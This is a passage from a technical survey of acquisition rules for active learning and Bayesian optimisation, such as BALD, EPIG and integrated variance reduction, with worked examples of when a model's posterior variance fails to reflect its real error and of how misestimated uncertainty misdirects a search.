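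$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(\theta\mid x,y)] = H[p(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y\mid x,\theta)].$$

The first form requires computing a new posterior for every candidate and every possible label, while the second uses only the current posterior. The second form takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which removes the uncertainty due to noise.

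Suppose that, averaged over models sampled from the posterior, the probability of "cat" is 50% for each of three photographs, so all three have an entropy of 0.69. For the first, every model assigns 50%, and BALD is zero. For the second, half the models predict 99% and half predict 1%, and BALD is 0.64. For the third, half predict 51% and half predict 49%, and BALD is 0.0002. A committee that only counts votes would score the second and third equally, because its votes would split evenly on both.

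Houlsby and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the class boundary. The entropy rule and the committee vote both did poorly on it. BALD needed the fewest labels on average across their classification datasets, although entropy did as well on many of the real ones, probably because those had little label noise.

For a Gaussian process with the same noise everywhere, BALD is the information gain from the UCB proof, $\frac{1}{2}\log(1+\sigma^2(x)/\sigma_n^2)$. It rises with the posterior variance, so the rule reduces to maximising that variance:

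$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \sigma^2(x).$$

This maximum-variance rule goes back to MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*.

### Global rules

BALD measures information about the parameters, which need not improve the predictions that someone wants. Although the parameters determine predictions everywhere, BALD's second form uses only predictions at the candidate. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A Gaussian process with signal and noise variances of 1 is used to predict between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but the learner queries the inputs $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. When $M$ is large, these inputs are too far apart to be informative about one another, so each label gives about $\frac{1}{2}\log 2 = 0.35$ nats of information. As $M$ grows, the total rises without limit while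 the information about the function between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

Global rules therefore require us to specify the inputs for which the model will make predictions, usually as a sample of $N$ target inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$.

Integrated variance reduction, which Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, applied to several kinds of model, selects the query that is expected to leave the lowest average variance over the targets. For a Gaussian process, let $c(x,x_j)$ be the posterior covariance between the function's values at the candidate and at target $j$. It is the kernel value $k(x,x_j)$ minus what the existing data already explain, $\mathbf{k}_x^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{x_j}$. The average fall in variance is

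$$\mathrm{IVR}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{c(x,x_j)^2}{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma_n^2}.$$

A candidate scores well if it covaries strongly with many targets. Its own variance appears in the denominator, so being uncertain is not enough.

Bickford Smith and colleagues' rule, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a candidate's label $y$ is expected to tell the model about the label $y_*$ of a randomly drawn target $x_*$:

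$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[H[p(y_*\mid x_*)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\right].$$

*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that Gaussian processes need no averaging over possible labels, since outcomes do not affect their posterior variance. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, give the resulting formula:

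$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log(1-\rho_j^2), \qquad \rho_j^2 = \frac{c(x,x_j)^2}{(\sigma^2(x)+\sigma_n^2)(\sigma^2(x_j)+\sigma_n^2)}.$$

EPIG counts proportional reductions, so halving the predictive variance at a target adds the same amount whether that variance was large or small. Integrated variance reduction gives more credit for halving a large one. (Bånkestad and colleagues also find that the edges of the search space distort maximum variance, integrated variance reduction and EPIG, each in a different way.)

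### An isolated input

This example uses the Gaussian process from the first section, with signal variance and lengthscale 1, noise variance 0.1 and a single measurement at $x=0$. The model must predict equally often at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 10, and the learner may query any of these inputs. The total variance a query removes across the five inputs is five times its IVR score.

| Candidate | Posterior variance | BALD | Variance removed | EPIG |
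|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1.80 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 2.13 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.85 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

The isolated input at 10 ranks first under both local rules and last under both global ones. Labelling it cuts the variance there from 1.00 to 0.09 but leaves the variance at the other four inputs unchanged. Labelling the input at 1.5 reduces the variance there by 0.81 and the total variance at the three inputs around it by another 1.32.

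After a label at 1.5, integrated variance reduction selects the isolated input at 10 next, because the four clustered inputs have a total variance of only 0.71 left. If the model had to predict at 10 three times as often as at each of the other inputs, both global rules would query it first. The global rules' choice therefore depends on how often the model must predict at each input, which local rules ignore.

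This matters most when the pool of unlabelled examples is large and messy. In a simulated classification problem, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD produced less accurate models as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contains more remote inputs. With 100,000 inputs it did much worse than choosing at random, while EPIG did well. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using a pool that contained all ten digits, EPIG's advantage over BALD was larger than with pools in which every digit was relevant.

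Integrated variance reduction can have only a small advantage over maximum variance on a well-chosen pool. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) compared the two rules in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*. On an artificial one-dimensional function, the integrated rule reduced prediction error faster. When they used the rules to predict a language model's scores on 78 mathematical skills, the errors followed similar trends. The integrated rule still lowered average uncertainty faster, as it is designed to do.

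### Expected error reduction

Expected error reduction takes the fall in the model's actual error as the value of a label. Let $E(x',D)$ be the excess risk at input $x'$ of a model trained on the data $D$. Then

$$\mathrm{EER}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[E(x',D) - E(x',D\cup\{(x,y)\})\right],$$

where $y$ follows the true distribution of labels at $x$, and $x'$ the true distribution of inputs. The unavoidable part of the loss is the same before and after retraining, so it cancels, and the score equals the expected fall in the model's total loss. If there is one label left to buy, the candidate with the highest score is therefore the best choice by definition. This no longer holds with several labels left. Paplhám and colleagues note that repeating the one-label rule does not in general find the best set, since two labels may be useful together and nearly useless apart.

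The excess risk at the candidate itself is a different, local quantity. Paplhám and colleagues found that choosing points to label by ordinary uncertainty scores generally worked better than choosing them by this excess risk, even where they could calculate it.

Expected error reduction is rarely computable because nobody knows the true label probabilities or the true excess risk, and the formula requires retraining the model for each possible label of each candidate. With a million photographs and ten classes, choosing one photograph to label would take ten million retraining runs, or about 19 years at one minute per run. Paplhám and colleagues say the score is exact only in simple settings such as ridge regression, a form of linear regression, under squared loss.

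Roy and McCallum made the calculation practical for sorting documents by topic:

1. For each candidate and each possible label, they add the pair to the training set and update the classifier.
2. They estimate the updated classifier's loss on the unlabelled documents from its own predictions. For log loss, this estimate is the average entropy.
3. They average the estimates over the possible labels, weighted by the current classifier's probabilities, and query the candidate with the lowest result.

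Their classifier, naive Bayes, relies on word counts, so adding one document changes only a few numbers. They also considered 250 randomly chosen candidates at a time. Choosing a query usually took under a second, while a person needs 30 seconds or more to label a document.

On the task of telling apart posts from two computing newsgroups, the method reached 85% of the maximum accuracy after 16 queries, while a version of query by committee that gives less weight to unusual documents needed 68. On a harder pair of newsgroups, the method needed 42 queries and query by committee needed 70. A version of the method that estimated the rate of wrong classifications instead of log loss did no better than choosing queries at random, and Roy and McCallum could not explain why.

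Step 2 is the weak point because it uses the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy. A label that made the classifier confident and wrong about every remaining document would give an estimated loss close to zero. Roy and McCallum acknowledge that their method favours labels that reinforce the classifier's existing predictions. They argue that this is reasonable because the most useful labels are usually consistent with its predictions for most of the examples. This argument depends on how good those predictions are, and naive Bayes is known for being overconfident. They averaged three classifiers trained on resampled data to make the probabilities less extreme.

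### The model's own variance in place of its error

EPIG and integrated variance reduction make the same substitution without retraining anything. Under squared loss, the excess risk at an input is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome. If the Gaussian process is correct, the expected squared gap given the data is the posterior variance. Replacing $E(x',D)$ with $\sigma^2(x')$ in the formula for expected error reduction therefore gives integrated variance reduction exactly. In the example above, a label at 1.5 would reduce the total squared error by 2.13 on average if the model is right. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that EPIG has the same relationship to log loss in classification. Labelling the input with the highest EPIG score minimises the expected loss after the label arrives, with the expectation taken under the model.

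Cohn and colleagues split the expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance, then explicitly assume that the bias is negligible and minimise the variance. An earlier paper, *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design* (Cohn, 1993), describes the variance of a network's output as the model's estimate of its own mean squared error. MacKay's criteria likewise assume that the set of possible models includes the truth, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

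Query by committee needs a further approximation, which *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) describes for simulators of differential equations. Solving the equations for a turbulent fluid, for example, can take days, so people train neural networks to imitate the solver. Each query is a starting state, and its label is the evolution the solver computes from that state.

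The first step is to treat the solver's unknown answer as if it were the prediction of a randomly drawn committee member. If $u_m$ and $u_{m'}$ are the predictions of two members drawn independently, and $\bar u$ is the committee's average, then the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_m-u_{m'}\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_m-\bar u\rVert^2,$$

which is twice the committee's variance. The five networks in the first section that predicted yields of 70 to 74% have a variance of 2, so the average squared difference between two draws is 4. If the true yield is 50%, the actual squared error of their average is 484, and nothing in the score reveals it.

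The second step is to assume that retraining mainly removes disagreement at or near the query. The candidate's score can then stand in for the improvement across all inputs, and calculating it doesn't require retraining a model. But this ignores how many other inputs lie nearby, which accounted for the whole difference between 1.5 and 10 in the example.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, plain query by committee had a higher average error than random selection on three of five equations, including both versions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. These results don't show which approximation caused the higher error. The algorithm chose eight starting states per round, and the highest-scoring ones may have been too similar. A variant that drew starting states at random, with probability proportional to the same committee score, had a lower average error than random selection on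 all five equations.

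## When posterior variance measures error and when it does not

Integrated variance reduction and EPIG use the model's uncertainty in place of its error. A two-line proof justifies this under squared loss, but only on average over all the functions the model allows, whereas someone choosing real queries faces one true function.

### The identity and its premises

Let $f(x)$ be the function's true value at $x$, $D$ the data so far, and $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ the posterior mean and variance. For any prediction $a$,

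$$\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-a)^2\mid D] = \mathbb{E}[(f(x)-\mu(x))^2\mid D] + (\mu(x)-a)^2,$$

because the cross term contains $\mathbb{E}[f(x)-\mu(x)\mid D]$, which is zero. Choosing $a=\mu(x)$ removes the last term and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-\mu(x))^2\mid D] = \sigma^2(x).$$

Under squared loss, the posterior mean is the best prediction, and the posterior variance is its expected squared error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* extends this to other losses by defining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under one's beliefs. This gives the variance for squared loss and the entropy for log loss.

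For the variance to match the errors that the model really makes, four things have to be true:

- The true function behaves like a random draw from the prior.
- The noise has the distribution that the model assumes.
- The posterior is exact, not an approximation.
- The prediction is the posterior mean, and squared error is the loss that matters.

The match between posterior variance and squared error does not depend on how the learner chose its queries, provided each choice depended only on earlier data. But it holds only on average over many problems. With a Gaussian posterior, the squared error at a single input is less than half the variance about half the time, and more than 3.8 times the variance about one time in twenty.

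The last premise, exactness, is usually easy to satisfy, since it holds for an ordinary Gaussian process, though not for ensembles or dropout. The first two premises are harder to check, and mistakes in them matter. In the first section, a single measurement at $x=0$ left a posterior variance of 0.29 at $x=0.5$, with an assumed lengthscale of 1 and an assumed noise variance of 0.1. If the true noise variance is 1, the expected squared error of that prediction is 0.87. If the noise variance is right but the true lengthscale is 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.73. The model's posterior variance would be 0.29 in both cases.

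While the kernel parameters and noise variance stay fixed, the posterior variance doesn't depend on the observed outcomes. This loses no information about the prediction error $f(x)-\mu(x)$ if the model is right, because the error is then statistically independent of those outcomes. But the outcomes are also the main evidence that a model is wrong, so more measurements don't necessarily make the variance reveal the mistake.

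Lahlou and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a Gaussian process's standard deviation greatly understated its error. They fitted the model to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2, and the true function went far outside the model's standard deviation in the gap. When they refitted it with five extra points, the standard deviation fell to almost zero everywhere.

### Excess risk, bias and variance

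Excess risk, the error that the variance is supposed to predict, depends on the true function, so nobody can calculate it from the model alone. Lahlou and colleagues split it by comparing the fitted model $\hat f$ with $h^*$, the best function in the set the model can represent. Writing $R(g,x)$ for the expected loss of a predictor $g$ at $x$,

$$R(\hat f,x)-R(f,x) = \underbrace{R(h^*,x)-R(f,x)}_{\text{model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f,x)-R(h^*,x)}_{\text{approximation uncertainty}}.$$

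Model uncertainty comes from the limits of that set, and approximation uncertainty comes from finite data and finite training. The second term can be negative at a single input because $h^*$ is the best function only on average over inputs.

The bias-variance decomposition splits the error differently. It imagines repeating the whole training process with new datasets and new random seeds. If $\bar f(x)$ is the average prediction over these repetitions, the expected squared error on a new measurement $y$ is

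$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat f(x))^2] = \underbrace{\sigma_n^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f(x)-\bar f(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

This variance measures how much the fitted model would change if the true function stayed fixed but the data were different. The posterior variance instead describes the uncertainty about the true function given the observed data. The two agree in simple cases such as linear regression with a flat prior, but neither includes the bias.

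Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, relate excess risk to the variance of any collection of models, whether or not the collection is a correct posterior. The average excess risk of models drawn from the collection equals the excess risk of their averaged prediction plus the variance, so the variance is a lower bound on the average excess risk. For the five networks that predicted yields of 70 to 74% when the true yield was 50%, the average squared error is 486, the sum of the squared error of their averaged prediction (484) and their variance (2).

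The bound is weaker than it sounds, because people normally use the averaged prediction. If the true yield is 72%, that prediction's error is zero, so the variance of 2 overestimates it.

Futami and colleagues trained neural networks on a noisy cubic function and on photographs labelled with the distance to each object. Variance and test error fell together as the training set grew, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But both were averaged over all inputs, so the correlations show only that variance can track overall progress. An acquisition function has to compare individual inputs, and the correlations don't show whether variance is higher at inputs where the error is larger.

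### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true function is $x^2$ and the model is a straight line with a flat prior on its slope and intercept. The data are 100 measurements spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, with a known noise variance of 0.01. The fitted line is almost horizontal, at a height of about 1/3, which is the average of $x^2$ over that range. The sum of the squared inputs is 33.3, so the posterior variance of the line's height at $x=1$ is

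$$\sigma^2(1) = 0.01\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1^2}{33.3}\right) = 0.0004.$$

The posterior standard deviation is 0.02. The true value is 1, so the error is about 0.67, or 33 standard deviations. In the bias-variance decomposition, the noise contributes 0.01, the squared bias 0.44 and the variance 0.0004. With 10,000 measurements, the standard deviation would be 0.002, but the error would still be about 0.67.

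The variance also ranks some inputs in the wrong order of error. At $x=0.58$, the line crosses the curve and the error is zero, but the variance is twice as large as at $x=0$, where the error is 0.33.

In practice people usually estimate the noise from the data, and the misfit then raises the uncertainty, but only slightly. The mean squared gap between curve and line is 0.089, which is indistinguishable from noise in the fit, so the estimated noise variance is about 0.10 instead of 0.01. The standard deviation at $x=1$ rises from 0.02 to about 0.06, less than a tenth of the error.

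This model would pass an ordinary calibration check because its 95% intervals contain about 97% of new measurements over the whole range, though they contain fewer than half at $x=1$.

Adding an $x^2$ term to the model fixes the problem. The standard deviation at $x=1$ rises from the straight line's 0.02 to 0.03, and the typical error drops to the same value.

### Eight methods and a known truth

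The same problem occurs in neural networks, where it is harder to see. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best function in the model's class.
- Estimation bias is the systematic gap between that best function and the average trained model. It comes from small training sets and from regularisation.
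- Data uncertainty is the variation that comes from having one training set and not another.
- Procedural uncertainty is the variation due to random starting weights and the order of the data.
- Distributional uncertainty comes from a difference between the training data and the data on which people use the model.

Lahlou and colleagues call approximation error "model uncertainty", and their "approximation uncertainty" covers the next three items. For the straight line, approximation error accounts for all of the 0.67 and data uncertainty for the 0.02.

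To measure these quantities, Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial function of one variable, $\sin(1/(5(x+0.16)^3))$. It oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where there is a lot. They drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each with different starting weights. The variance across all 200 networks is the reference value and includes both data and procedural uncertainty. The average variance among networks trained on the same dataset gives the procedural part.

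They then ran eight methods that each estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single dataset. The table gives each method's average stated variance and its average bias, squared to match the units of the variance.

| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Squared bias, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Squared bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
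| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.017 |

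A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random resample of the data, and evidential regression trains one network to output its own uncertainty. The last three methods approximate the posterior over a network's weights.

None of the eight methods measures bias. For the first five, the squared bias is larger than the reported variance with either amount of data. The Gaussian process improves least. With five times as much data, its variance stays the same and its squared bias falls by only a fifth, probably because a single lengthscale cannot suit both halves of this function.

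Most of the methods miss part of the variance too. The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects procedural uncertainty but not data uncertainty. Bootstrap ensembles should capture some of the data uncertainty, but here they came no closer to the reference. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that estimates fall systematically below the reference, but the table's averages for the last three methods contradict this. With 100 examples, variational inference gives about twice the reference value, and the other two give 50 to 100 times the reference value. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high values to a failure to learn the function.

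Jiménez and colleagues found a similar result for deep ensembles in a test on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, where the task was to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. They split the data into 100 parts and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave a variance estimate of 0.0083.

The missing bias often appears as noise, as it did with the straight line. Many networks predict a noise variance for each input along with the outcome. If such a network's prediction is off by $f(x)-\hat f(x)$, its estimated noise variance is on average

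$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma_n^2(x)] = \sigma_n^2(x) + (f(x)-\hat f(x))^2.$$

The deep ensemble estimated substantial noise and little epistemic uncertainty on the left of the artificial function, where the true noise was close to zero. More data corrected the noise estimates on the right but not on the left. This error is particularly bad for BALD, which subtracts any bias included in the model's noise estimate.

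### When more of the same data does not help

Even a perfectly specified model can have epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind will not reduce. Reducibility is often part of the definition, as in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), which describes epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total. Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample with two possible inputs, 0 and 1.

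Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, $J$. Every label at input 0 is a new, unrelated coin toss. Every label at input 1 equals $J$. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1. The usual information measure of epistemic uncertainty, the one BALD uses, is $\log 2$, or 0.69. More labels from input 0 don't change it, but one label from input 1 reduces it to zero.

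Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. This example is easy for an acquisition function that can query input 1, since BALD would choose that input immediately. The danger is for systems that respond to high uncertainty by collecting more of the same kind of data, or whose candidate pool barely covers the relevant region. Suppose labels at input 1 match $J$ only 90% of the time, which lowers the initial epistemic uncertainty to 0.37. Ten labels from input 1 reduce the uncertainty to below 0.01. If only one training example in a thousand comes from input 1, more than a quarter of the initial uncertainty remains on average after 780 labels.

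Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation $Z$ is expected to reduce epistemic uncertainty about a target outcome $Y_*$:

$$\Delta(Z) = I(J;Z\mid D) - I(J;Z\mid Y_*,D).$$

The first term is the information $Z$ gives about $J$. The second is the information $Z$ would still give about $J$ if $Y_*$ were already known, which does not help predict $Y_*$. BALD's score corresponds to the first term alone.

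The difference can be negative. Young shows this with two Gaussian processes that are identical between −3 and 3 but have different amplitudes outside. Data from inside that range cannot identify the true process, and as the number of observations grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at $x=4$ rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145. Young concludes that such data hurt, which seems too strong because an observation cannot raise the total uncertainty about $Y_*$ on average. If the epistemic part goes up, the aleatoric part must go down by at least as much.

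Young's two theorems about ensembles bear more directly on acquisition functions that use disagreement. The first covers predictors that people train on many simulated datasets, so that they map a new dataset straight to a prediction. It makes three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the correct Bayesian prediction, and it is the only one with the lowest expected loss.
- With enough training, every random seed leads to that prediction.
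- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members agree.

Disagreement then goes to zero with more training, while the epistemic uncertainty does not change. In the coin example, the best prediction at input 1 is 50%, so every well-trained member predicts 50%. An ensemble that sampled from the posterior would have half its members predicting 90% and half 10%. Young trained eight small networks on the noisy version, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.37. Their disagreement fell from 0.23 to 0.00035 as the length of training increased 3,000-fold. Their predictions were right, but did not distinguish ignorance of $J$ from pure chance.

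The second theorem covers networks trained once on a single dataset that they fit perfectly. It treats the simplified case of a noiseless linear model with more parameters than data points. The starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, and gradient descent changes them only in directions that the data determine. The ensemble's variance at $x_*$ is $\alpha^2\lVert Px_*\rVert^2$, where $P$ is the projection onto the remaining directions. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px_*\rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value. Young checked this with 256-member ensembles, 60 parameters and 20 data points, and the variances matched the formula to within about 2%.

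The factor is the same at every input, so in this linear case it could distort EI and UCB but would not change how a rule based on variance alone ranks candidates. In practice, ensembles fall somewhere between the cases the two theorems cover, because people stop training early and tune the starting weights.

### Do flexible models have this problem?

Modern models may be flexible enough to have little bias, since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function with almost no error. Futami and colleagues defend their assumptions on this basis, arguing that a deep network can represent the true average outcome even if the noise model is wrong.

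The reply is right when there are plenty of data near the inputs that matter and training is thorough enough to use them. It fails more often when data are scarce, because many functions then fit the data and the choice between them depends on regularisation, early stopping and priors. These favour smoother or simpler functions, which reduces variance but adds estimation bias. In the table, going from 100 to 500 examples cut the deep ensemble's squared bias by about half, but the squared bias was still more than twice the stated variance. Bayesian optimisation often starts with far fewer measurements than that.

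Flexibility does not help in the coin example, because the training data contain no information about the answer. It also did not make up for the Gaussian process's wrong lengthscale in Neiswanger and Ramdas's experiment.

### Does bias count as epistemic uncertainty?

Lahlou et al. and Jiménez et al. count bias as epistemic uncertainty. They argue that bias comes from a lack of knowledge, since a person who knew the right form of the function would not make the error, and that it can be reduced, unlike noise. Lahlou et al. add that new examples can reduce a neural network's bias as well as its variance, because the data affect which functions training reaches. On this view, any estimate of epistemic uncertainty that measures only spread is incomplete.

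*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues for distinguishing uncertainty from error. Uncertainty describes a state of belief, so a person can be certain of something false. Model-based uncertainty can serve as an estimate of the loss, and is the best estimate if one accepts the model's beliefs, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate. Checking its accuracy requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

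Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, partly defends the variance for two-class problems. Hoarau groups together all inputs for which a model gives the same distribution over the probability of "yes", and calls the model epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the frequency of "yes" equals that distribution's mean. This holds exactly when the variance equals the expected squared gap between a probability drawn at random from that distribution and the group's frequency. A group's frequency can be estimated from data, unlike the true probability at a single input.

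Epistemic calibration is defined over groups of inputs, whereas a query is a single input. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 90% for half the inputs and 10% for the other half, and every member of an ensemble predicts 50% for all of them. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated with zero variance, but every prediction is wrong by 40 percentage points. Hoarau acknowledges that Jiménez and colleagues define bias by the true probability at each input, and presents the two results as compatible.

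The dispute is mostly about terminology, since both sides accept that a model can be confidently wrong and that its variance will not reflect this. Whether a new label could reduce the bias matters more for choosing queries. A straight-line model cannot fit a curve however many labels it gets, so a rule that kept querying $x=1$ because of the large error there would waste queries. But a neural network that has smoothed over a sharp peak may well learn it from a few labels nearby.

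## How wrong uncertainty misdirects a search for the optimum

A surrogate's standard deviations can be too small, too large, or wrong relative to one another. Standard deviations that are too small, as in the earlier example of candidates A and B, are usually the most harmful in a search for an optimum.

A standard deviation that is too large can lead the search to query a poor candidate. Suppose the incumbent is still 1.0 and a new candidate has mean 0.5 and a correct standard deviation of 0.2. Its EI is 0.0004 and its UCB with a multiplier of 2 is 0.9, so both rules rank it far below A and B. If the surrogate doubles that standard deviation, EI rises fiftyfold to 0.020 and UCB rises to 1.3, which puts the candidate ahead of A under UCB. Querying it would use up an experiment and probably return a value near 0.5.

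Standard deviations can also be reasonable on average but lead the acquisition function to rank candidates wrongly. Suppose the function is smooth in one region and rough in another, but the surrogate has a single lengthscale. The best candidate in the smooth region has mean 0.75 and a correct standard deviation of 0.1, and the best one in the rough region has mean 0.7 and a correct standard deviation of 0.4. The surrogate gives both a standard deviation of 0.25. EI is 0.021 for the smooth candidate and 0.014 for the rough one, and UCB is 1.25 and 1.20, so both rules query the smooth region first. With the correct standard deviations, EI would favour the rough candidate, at 0.052 against 0.0002. Multiplying both of the surrogate's standard deviations by the same number cannot fix the ranking, because they would still be equal and the smooth candidate would still have the higher mean.

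### Measurements that happen to agree

A few measurements can make a function look much smoother than it is. In an extreme case, the true function is a sine wave and every initial measurement falls on a crest. All the outcomes are 1, so the maximum likelihood estimates are 1 for the mean and 0 for the signal variance. The surrogate then predicts a flat function with no uncertainty, and EI is zero everywhere.

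Milder coincidences have a similar effect, and with two measurements the calculation is short. Suppose the input ranges from 0 to 1, and noiseless measurements at the two ends give $a = 1$ at $x=0$ and $b = 0.9$ at $x=1$. The prior mean is 0, and the optimiser picks the signal variance and the lengthscale by maximum likelihood. Let $\rho$ be the kernel's correlation between the two ends. With the best signal variance for each $\rho$, the log likelihood is, up to a constant,

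$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2) - \log(a^2+b^2-2\rho ab),$$

which is highest at

$$\hat\rho = \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2} = \frac{1.80}{1.81} = 0.994.$$

For a squared exponential kernel, this means a lengthscale of 9.5, almost ten times the width of the search interval. At $x=0.5$, the surrogate has a mean of 0.951 and a standard deviation of 0.0019. If the true lengthscale is 0.3 and the estimated signal variance is right, the mean should be 0.47 and the standard deviation 0.89.

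With the correct kernel, the midpoint has an EI of 0.15 and a UCB of 2.25, so it is well worth querying. With the estimated kernel, its UCB is 0.955, which is below the incumbent, and the UCB multiplier would have to be 26 instead of 2 to raise it to the incumbent's value. EI with this kernel is below $10^{-40}$ everywhere and peaks less than 0.01 away from the better of the two endpoints.

Such coincidences are fairly common with two points. If the outcomes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the estimated correlation exceeds 0.9 about one time in seven. The estimated lengthscale is then more than twice the distance between the points, and the standard deviation halfway between them is less than 4% of its prior value. Real searches start with more measurements, which makes such coincidences rarer, but they often estimate a separate lengthscale for every input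 variable.

### Why the next queries may not correct the lengthscale

The optimiser refits the surrogate after each query, so a bad lengthscale need not last. In the example, EI puts the next query at about $x=0.006$. A function with lengthscale 0.3 would typically change by about 0.02 between $x=0$ and that point. This is hundreds of times the surrogate's standard deviation there, so a noiseless measurement would expose the mistake immediately. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the change would be too small to notice.

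The mistake can also last if the function is smooth around the incumbent and rough elsewhere. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, identify this risk when the lengthscale is chosen by maximum likelihood. The surrogate assigns low uncertainty everywhere else, so the optimiser keeps measuring near the incumbent, and those measurements support the long lengthscale. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) gives an example in which the true function lies outside the confidence band and GP-UCB collects data only at a local optimum.

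Clustered queries can also shrink the signal variance, whose maximum likelihood estimate is $\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, with $K$ here computed for a signal variance of 1. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, explain that highly correlated measurements are easy to fit, which pushes this estimate down. EI then selects another highly correlated query. Rescaling the outcomes after each query strengthens the effect, so they rescale the outcomes to unit variance but keep the signal variance fixed at 1. (Bull's non-convergence theorem relies on a similar shrinkage.)

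No finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow peak between them, so the algorithm in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* slowly widens the set of functions that the surrogate allows. This guarantees that it eventually finds the global optimum, but it requires more exploration than an optimiser given the right kernel. Ziomek and colleagues reduce this extra exploration. Their bound on optimisation regret exceeds that of an optimiser with the best lengthscale by a factor of only $\log g(T)$, where $g(T)$ is the corresponding factor for the earlier algorithm. Their method also did better than maximum likelihood on synthetic and real problems.

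### Neural surrogates

Neural networks have no lengthscale to misestimate, but they can still be overconfident. The deep ensemble that Jiménez and colleagues trained on 100 examples had a typical bias nearly twice its predicted standard deviation. Errors this large relative to the predicted uncertainty could easily reverse EI's choice between close candidates such as A and B. But Jiménez and colleagues measured prediction errors without running a search, so their result does not show how often such errors would affect candidates near the top of the ranking.

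*Imprecise Bayesian optimization* (Rodemann and Augustin, 2024) summarises a simulation study in which well-calibrated surrogates tended to reach lower optimisation regret. The correlation weakened when the analysis controlled for the type of surrogate, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of calibration came from using a better kind of model.

### High variance at the edges

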